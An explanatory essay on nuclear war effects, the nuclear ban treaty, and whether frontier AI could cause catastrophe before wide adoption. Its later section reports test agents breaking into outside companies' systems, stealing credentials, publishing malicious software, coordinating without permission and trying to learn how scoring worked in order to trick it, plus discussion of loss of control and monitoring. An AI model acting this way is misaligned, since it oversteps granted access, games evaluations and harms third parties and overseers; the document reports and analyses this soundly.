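More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons and no say in what the nine nuclear-armed states do with theirs, even though a nuclear war could starve people thousands of kilometres from the nearest target. Since the 1950s these countries have tried to reduce the danger with protests, regional treaties and court cases, and more recently with a treaty that bans the weapons.

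### Smoke, harvests and famine

A nuclear explosion over a city would start many fires at once. In some conditions they could merge, as they did at Hiroshima, into a firestorm that draws in air and drives smoke upwards. The soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air, so it keeps rising. If it reaches the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, it spreads around the world and stays for years. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and the growing season may become too short for crops to ripen. Scientists in the 1980s called the extreme version "nuclear winter".

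Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes the best-known estimate of how many people would starve after a nuclear war, made in 2022 by a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The team fed six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results to estimate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could still feed. The first five rows of the table are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

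| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

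In the smallest case, calories from the world's main crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. In the largest case, they fall by about 90 per cent within four years, and the world's farmland cools by more than the planet did in the last ice age.

The cold does most damage to farms far from the equator. With 27 million tonnes of soot from a war in South Asia, calorie production would fall by at least 30 per cent in Britain, France, Russia, China, North Korea and the United States, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan. (This leaves out the damage from the bombs themselves.)

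The estimated death toll from famine depends as much on trade and politics as on the climate. The estimate assumes that all international trade in food stops and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. With 47 million tonnes of soot, this leaves 2.5 billion people without food. The same harvests could feed everyone if governments shared them equally across the world, gave people all of the animal feed and wasted nothing, though nobody expects them to do all of this.

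The amount of soot is the most disputed number. Jon Reisner's team at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires from a small war between India and Pakistan. *Extinction of the human species* compares the two groups and notes that Reisner's team predicted a milder outcome because much less soot would form and spread. Xia's colleagues objected that Reisner had modelled an American suburb, which has less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation too early. Reisner's team stood by its result.

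Real fires provide only limited evidence on this question. Nagasaki burned without a firestorm, so a nuclear explosion does not always cause one. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and affected the climate much less than some nuclear winter researchers had warned. But smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. That supports one step of the theory, but those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest case in the table.

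Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) reports that the US Congress ordered an independent review of research on the environmental effects of nuclear war in 2021. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), follows the path from the choice of targets to the effects on societies. It finds the greatest uncertainty near the start, in how cities burn and how much they emit, and at the end, in how people respond, with errors building up from step to step. The National Academies recommended that American agencies support projects to compare the competing models. Committee members also wanted more work on the range of possible outcomes and less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

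The review left out radioactive fallout, but a new United Nations panel will cover it. The General Assembly voted in 2024 to set up the panel of 21 scientists, over the objections of France, Russia and Britain, and expects its report in 2027. The panel gives countries without nuclear weapons a source of evidence that does not depend on nuclear-armed states' laboratories.

Until those results arrive, the exact totals in the table are highly uncertain. But a large nuclear war would badly hurt countries outside it even without a nuclear winter. Many countries import much of their grain, fuel or fertiliser, and a war that destroyed the economies of Russia, Europe and the United States would cut off many of those imports.

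Any government can prepare for food shortages after a nuclear war without asking permission. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if its foreign trade stopped, with and without a nuclear winter. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets that people could produce with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Such plans would also be useful after a huge volcanic eruption, which could also dim the sun. They would be much harder to carry out in a poor country that already imports its food. Xia's team expected that Australia and New Zealand would probably face an influx of refugees.

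### What nuclear tests did to other people's countries

Nuclear-armed states have already harmed people elsewhere through weapons tests. They have set off more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), many in colonies or other territories whose people had no say in the tests.

The United States carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it governed them on behalf of the United Nations. The largest, Castle Bravo, exploded on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Powdery fallout fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 150 kilometres away, and American ships did not evacuate the people until two days later. They returned in 1957 after officials told them it was safe, then left again in 1985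 because they no longer believed it. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September.

Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that the tests would cause about 170 extra cancers among the Marshall Islanders alive at the time, or one to two per cent of all their cancers. Among the 82 people on or near Rongelap in 1954, they put the share at more than half. A tribunal awarded the islanders over $2 billion in compensation, but the United States had provided a fund of only $150 million, which ran out.

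The Soviet Union carried out 456 tests near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, more than 100 of them above ground. Doctors secretly studied nearby villagers at a clinic disguised as a centre for brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. Kazakh officials say the tests affected about 1.5 million people, but nobody measured most of their radiation doses, so the number who became ill is uncertain. France tested 17 weapons in Algeria and then 193 in French Polynesia. Britain tested weapons in Australia and on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

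Protests against testing had some success. Weeks after Castle Bravo, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. Scientists then found radioactive strontium from the explosions in milk and children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. France did not join them, so Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, in 1973. France refused to appear, but said in 1974 that it would stop its atmospheric tests, and the court ruled that this promise was binding. In Kazakhstan, a mass movement that began in 1989 helped close the Semipalatinsk test site two years later.

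A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it has not come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. The other nuclear-armed states had their own reasons to stop, since they could maintain their existing weapons without test explosions and a ban makes it harder for new states to develop nuclear weapons. Public anger about testing probably worked as well as it did because these states could do without tests.

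### Free zones and court cases

Countries can also keep nuclear weapons off their own land. Five regional treaties create nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, with more than 100 members between them. Each treaty has a protocol under which the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five have ratified the Latin American protocol, though with reservations. By 2025 none had signed the South-East Asian protocol, and the United States had not ratified the other three.

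A nuclear-weapon-free zone can reduce the chance that its members become targets, but it cannot protect them from the soot of a nuclear war elsewhere. It can also weaken a member's defense ties with a nuclear-armed ally. In the 1980s, the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand after the country refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

Diplomacy had fallen short, so other states sought a legal ruling. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever legal. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court found that the threat or use of these weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war, which forbid attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. But it could not decide whether this would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when the survival of a state was at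 stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and it passed on the president's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every case.

All the judges agreed that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. This goes a little further than the NPT, which requires its members only to pursue negotiations. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the nuclear-armed states continued to treat their arsenals as legal.

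The Marshall Islands tried to enforce that duty in April 2014 by filing cases against all nine holders, arguing that they had failed to negotiate. Both states must accept the court's jurisdiction before it can hear a case, and only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance. Only those three cases went ahead, and the court dismissed them in October 2016. It found that no legal dispute had existed at the time of filing, because the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands objected to their conduct in particular. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases, and eight to eight in the British case, which was decided by the president's casting vote.

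This was a strange ground for dismissal, since by the time of the hearings the three governments knew what the Marshall Islands accused them of. The court never considered whether any of the nine had broken the law. A state could in principle give notice of its complaint and file again, but in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to make such cases harder to bring.

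### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

By then many governments had turned to writing new law. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The first concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of even one explosion. The third drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain. According to Common Dreams, a fourth conference was held later in Vienna.

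Arms control talks usually concern the balance between rival arsenals, on which only the states that have them have much to say. The hosts deliberately focused instead on burns, fallout and famine, which any country could discuss. The Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, also took part. Austria then asked governments to promise to work for a legal ban, and more than 120 did.

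On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had campaigned for the treaty, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

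Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not let another state station them on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do any of these things. The ban on help and encouragement makes membership difficult for an ally that takes part in American nuclear planning, even if it hosts no weapons.

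A nuclear-armed state can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first, as South Africa did before it joined the NPT, and then let an international authority check that none are left. Or it can join with its arsenal intact, but it must then take the weapons out of operation at once, submit a plan within 60 days and destroy them by a deadline. In 2022 the members set that deadline at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that joins while hosting another country's weapons must have them removed within 90 days.

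The treaty also requires members to provide medical care, rehabilitation, and social and economic support to people on their territory whom nuclear weapons have harmed, and to take steps towards cleaning up contaminated land. Other members must help if they can. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist the countries it affected, but no state that has used or tested them has joined. For now, the first duty falls on the victims' own governments. This is an odd result for countries like Kiribati, where other states carried out the tests, and it is one reason why the Marshall Islands, which voted for the treaty in 2017, held back from joining.

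### The first review conference

The members had held three ordinary meetings by the time the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. There were then 75 members, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these 101 states are slightly more than half of the world's countries. Another 46 states came as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

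So did Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks in war. On 3 December, while the conference was meeting, the General Assembly adopted Japan's resolution calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, as it has every year for 33 years. Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports that 148 countries voted for it. Japan relies on American nuclear protection. Its resolution asks only for practical steps towards abolition, whereas the treaty would forbid Japan to encourage the United States to use nuclear weapons in Japan's defence.

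The conference ended on 4 December with an agreed declaration, which the NPT's members had failed to produce in May. Agreement was much easier because the nuclear-armed states did not attend. The declaration expressed alarm at the modernisation of nuclear arsenals and at talk that could make the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal. It called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and stop relying on them in their military doctrines.

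The members agreed on a programme, run by the United Nations, to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of money from governments and other donors. They put off creating an international trust fund, for which they already had a draft outline. The programme may reach some people sooner than a fund would, but it relies on donors coming forward, and the states that carried out most of the tests are not members.

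Some nuclear-armed states are acting separately to address the effects of their tests. Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before. ICAN reported that France's National Assembly voted during the conference to widen support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and Polynesia. Parke told reporters that the conference had influenced both decisions. The timing gives her claim some support, but veterans and Polynesians had campaigned for years before the treaty existed, and either government might have acted anyway.

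### Objections to the ban

Critics usually begin with the states that have not joined the treaty. A treaty binds only its members, and the United States, Britain and France said on the day this one was adopted that they never intended to join. NATO has also rejected any suggestion that the treaty creates customary law, which can bind states that have not signed. In almost six years in force, the treaty has not required any state to dismantle a warhead.

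Supporters reply that they never expected nuclear-armed states to join early. They wanted to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties had done with landmines and cluster bombs. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on landmines, but for many years it largely stopped using them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because landmines had limited military value to a rich army, while governments with nuclear weapons believe their survival may depend on them. Even the landmine ban has begun to lose members. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

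Critics also often object to the treaty's verification rules. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to keep their existing safeguards and to have at least a basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it does not require them to adopt the stricter Additional Protocol. It also does not name the authority that would check a holder's disarmament. Kawasaki (2026) reports in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* that members were still discussing which body and which techniques to use.

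The first of these gaps makes little practical difference, since nearly all the members were already bound by the NPT and states that have the Additional Protocol must keep it. The second would be serious if a nuclear-armed state wanted to join. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how to build one, and then confirm that no others were hidden elsewhere. Accounting for South Africa's six bombs was hard, and Russia and the United States have thousands each. But no treaty has solved this problem, and the NPT has no rules for verifying disarmament, so the gap is a reason to research verification but not much of a reason to prefer the NPT.

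The deepest disagreement is about deterrence. Nuclear-armed states and their allies think nuclear weapons have prevented war between great powers, and that a ban would disarm only those who obeyed it. Campaigners can lobby legislators in The Hague or Washington, but they have few ways to pressure Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If the campaign succeeded only in democracies, those countries could face nuclear-armed enemies without a nuclear deterrent.

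Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who chaired the conference, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons forever without ever using them "defies credibility". Small yearly risks accumulate, which supports his claim. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is between 0.05 and 1 per cent, the chance over a century is between 5 and 63 per cent, and it keeps rising after that. He also argued that relying on an ally's weapons encourages other countries to want their own, according to Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*. The evidence supports this argument less well, since American protection seems to have persuaded several allies not to build a bomb.

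Mabhongo's first argument shows that the present arrangement cannot last indefinitely, but whether abolition would be safer depends on what a disarmed world would be like. People would still know how to make nuclear weapons, and in a crisis each side might race to rebuild them before the other did. There might also be more large conventional wars, as Waltz feared. Supporters of abolition still have to show that inspections and alliances could handle both dangers, since the treaty does not specify who would carry out the inspections.

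### Money and public opinion

Supporters also hope that the ban will discourage investors. ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, have counted the banks, pension funds and other institutions that finance companies involved in making nuclear weapons. The number fell from 338 in their 2021 report to 260 in early 2025. ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, was one of the largest to leave. It announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in such companies and mentioned the new treaty among its reasons.

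The remaining investors, however, held about $514 billion in shares and bonds in the 2025 report, up from $477 billion a year earlier. Much of the increase probably reflects rising share prices. But it also shows the limits of divestment, because when one fund sells its shares another buys them, and the companies depend on government contracts. Some European funds have loosened their rules on weapons makers since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

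The public favours the treaty more than governments do, though its support may be shallow. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog found in a survey experiment that about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join. Support fell among people who read the government's arguments against joining. In 2021, 57 per cent of people in Germany, where the United States keeps some of its nuclear bombs, wanted them removed. A year later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 52 per cent wanted them to stay or increase in number.

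Some diplomatic language has changed as the treaty's supporters wanted. In June 2022 the treaty's members declared that any threat to use nuclear weapons was illegal. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six of the nine states with nuclear weapons, agreed in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". ICAN claims some of the credit. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had already frightened many governments, so the G20 might well have said this without the treaty. The statement did not stop Russia from making further threats.

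The United States seems to have thought the treaty might matter. In 2017 Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary, reportedly warned Sweden that signing could harm military cooperation with the United States. Sweden had voted for the text but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024. In 2020, as the treaty neared the 50 ratifications it needed to come into force, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw.

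The risk to the United States was that an ally might join the treaty. If Belgium or the Netherlands joined, the American nuclear bombs on its territory would have to be removed within 90 days, which would be the first time the treaty had led to the removal of any nuclear weapon. Neither government is close to joining. Germany and Norway attended the first two meetings of the treaty's members as observers, but did not attend the third in 2025.

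## Could AI cause a catastrophe before it is widely adopted?

The danger from existing nuclear arsenals does not depend on how many countries use civilian nuclear technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) could pose a similar danger if a few companies or governments were able to cause a catastrophe with it before it was widely used. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including those their developers have not released.

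Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case against this worry in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform economies, but over decades, and they think governments can handle its dangers much as they have handled those of earlier technologies.

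### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it. They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then adopt the products, which spread through the economy, often only after workplaces and laws have changed. A new model that does well in tests has completed only the first stage. In September 2025 they wrote more bluntly in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

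"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slow, and offers a good deal of evidence. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

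Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. More complex tools can fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it missed two-thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how quickly they can improve.

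Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions have time to adapt. Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. Waymo, which was cautious, has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went worse, because the harm done by a recommendation algorithm is hard to prove and regulators were slow to act.

They also expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

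The evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is relevant to catastrophe only if catastrophe also requires wide adoption. Nuclear technology could cause a catastrophe before it was widely adopted, since the first atomic bombs came years before nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is mainly that people can keep control of AI systems through monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, even if the systems do not reliably act as their developers intend. They think this is not especially hard.

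### Power stations or bombs?

Narayanan and Kapoor think accidents with AI that people deploy for harmless purposes should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Governments raced to build bombs but not power stations. Unsafe reactors mainly harmed the countries that had them, and that harm turned the public in many countries against the industry. By the same logic, a country that rushed unsafe AI into its hospitals would suffer most of the consequences itself, so its rivals would have little reason to do the same.

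This is a reasonable way to think about a faulty medical program. It works less well for failures that cross borders, as Chernobyl's fallout did. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that military AI is a concern, but they leave it out because it involves secret capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Military AI is the first place to look for an equivalent of a nuclear arsenal, so their essay does not show whether one exists.

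They also object to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most of the work people do, as a milestone like the first bomb. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, they argue that a working bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project partly because people could observe whether they had one, whereas nobody can tell when an AI system is released whether it will transform the world, because that depends on how people use it. This is probably right about economic effects, but it doesn't rule out a system doing serious damage before its release.

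The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, because AI's harm may come through slow and uncertain chains of disruption, such as disinformation that makes people distrust one another. The comparison fits harms that grow as more people use AI, but a nuclear winter would itself begin with a few people ordering an attack.

### Attackers need not wait

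In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI and jobs but was much more worried about AI's dangers. He thought AI might justify extraordinary government controls on what companies can release. In their reply, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

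Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse. Their case for protection against misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Their best evidence is from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had better access to their own systems and could repair flaws before anyone exploited them. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

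Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often have weak defences. They want governments to help these organisations test their systems with AI and to reward people who report flaws. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

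The main alternative is non-proliferation, which for AI would mean keeping the most powerful models in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would fail, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They also think it would leave society relying on a single barrier and badly prepared if it failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks, since one fix can protect everyone who installs it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a new disease could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and defences that have not been built offer little reassurance about existing models. They favour the open release of models, partly so that defenders can use them, but accept that this could make an extremely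 powerful AI harder to control.

### What each kind of catastrophe needs

The possible catastrophes differ in how many people must be using AI before they can happen.

| Possible catastrophe | The least it needs | What wider adoption would change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it | Development alone | The model could reach more systems, but people would have more practice at controlling AI |
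| A major cyberattack | Access by a few users | There would be more attackers, but more defenders would have AI too |
| A biological or chemical attack with AI's help | Access by a few users, who also need materials, equipment and practical skill | More people could attempt it |
| Economic disruption, such as mass unemployment | Use by a large share of firms | The harm comes from adoption itself |

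The argument from slow adoption works well for the last row of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor would add rising inequality and the decline of the free press to that row, and they think such harms deserve more attention than catastrophes. The argument does not work for the two middle rows, as Narayanan and Kapoor now accept in the case of misuse.

In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that the rush to develop AGI is causing developers to cut corners, which could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would free any nuclear power from the threat of retaliation, but he thinks it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people.

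Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of these dangers. They mean that the true risk might be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more research is unlikely to remove it.

A model that escaped its developer could do damage only through things it could reach, such as computer networks, bank accounts and people. Most of these were already connected long before anyone used a chatbot, so slow adoption of AI limits the damage from an escaped model much less than it limits unemployment caused by AI.

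### Break-ins during tests

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack by having it try to break into computers in a sealed-off environment. In July 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models being tested had broken into real organisations' computers.

The tests at OpenAI used agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a long task on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and later gained control of a group of computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI says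 none of this affected its products or its customers' data. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

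*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report. In their written reasoning, they most often said that they wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores, because the scoring program did not work as they assumed.

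OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several other signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, the company's Claude models had broken into three organisations. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

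In the most serious case, Claude took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. An older model had reached the same conclusion in the first case but carried on. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

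Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers do so many runs that even rare failures will recur. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies.

### Two readings of the incidents

These incidents support the comparison with nuclear weapons in one important respect, because they happened without any customers. In *Fragments* (2026), the software developer Martin Fowler compares them to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, uses the same phrase in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

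These incidents are also evidence against the idea that AI systems will prove themselves in harmless settings before they can do serious harm. The tests were meant to be harmless, but developers had switched off many of the protections that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. In this respect the models were more dangerous before release than they would have been afterwards, the reverse of what the argument from slow adoption suggests.

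As of early September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of main essays included none on these incidents, but their earlier work suggests the reply that the damage was small and fell on connected systems that people can defend. Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the public software registry automatically removed Claude's malicious package. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

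Better precautions by the developers would also have helped. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a model acting against its developer's intentions.

Some evidence suggests that restricting AI made the defence harder. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to protect itself and had to use Chinese ones. The American government had required the two companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that such limits can leave defenders without the tools they need.

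But it also shows a problem with relying on resilience. If a model escapes during testing, before its release, defenders elsewhere will not have been able to use it to find their own weaknesses. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who could investigate an intrusion, but many schools and hospitals have no such staff.

The limited damage is only mildly reassuring, partly because most of what is known about it comes from the companies involved. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not assess how far the break-in went. The agents were also trying to pass a test, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a model with a more harmful aim could do.

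The comparison with nuclear accidents can make the July incidents sound worse than they were. Either of the Goldsboro bombs could have destroyed a city, but nobody has shown that the models in the July incidents could have killed large numbers of people. The incidents are good evidence that AI can harm outsiders before anyone adopts it, but much weaker evidence that it can already cause a catastrophe that way.

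These tests do weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. In their 2025 essay, they approved of regulators focusing on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency rules. Rules that apply only when a hospital or bank starts using a model would not have covered any of these tests. Stronger defences for the victims would have helped, but so would requiring developers to seal off their tests properly and monitor them as they run. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, but it introduced that rule itself and could drop it.

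## How few developers and governments hold frontier AI, and can it stay that way?

Rules on how developers train and test frontier AI would need to cover only a few organisations. Counting them is harder than counting nuclear-armed states. A nuclear test shows that a state has the bomb, and even a crude bomb transforms its position. AI becomes more useful gradually, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out, so any count of frontier developers depends on where the cut-off is set.

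### Counting the developers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest, with about 159 points. The table counts a developer if its best model was within a set number of points of that score. For scale, about eight points separated GPT-5.5 from GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

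| Distance from the best model | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 points | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta | United States |
| Up to 10 points | The same four, plus Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai | United States, China |

Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are borderline. Their 2025 models missed both cut-offs, but both companies have since released stronger ones. A reasonable count is therefore four to nine developers in one or two countries. France might be a third country, because Mistral released a new model in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* is weak evidence for adding France, since the article is mainly about financial tasks.

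The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range is 151 to 164 points for Meta's best model and 148 to 159 for Moonshot's, so the two could be closer than the table suggests. The index also leaves out models that developers have not let anyone else test.

### Who has the computing power

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips. Epoch estimates where these chips end up (*Geopolitics of AI*), who owns them (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), and how many the leading developers use (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). It counts the chips in equivalents of a common one, the Nvidia H100. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents.

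| Who | Share of the world's AI computing power | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Chips that have ended up there since 2022 |
| China | About 10% | Chips that have ended up there since 2022 |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 71% | Chips owned at the end of 2025 |
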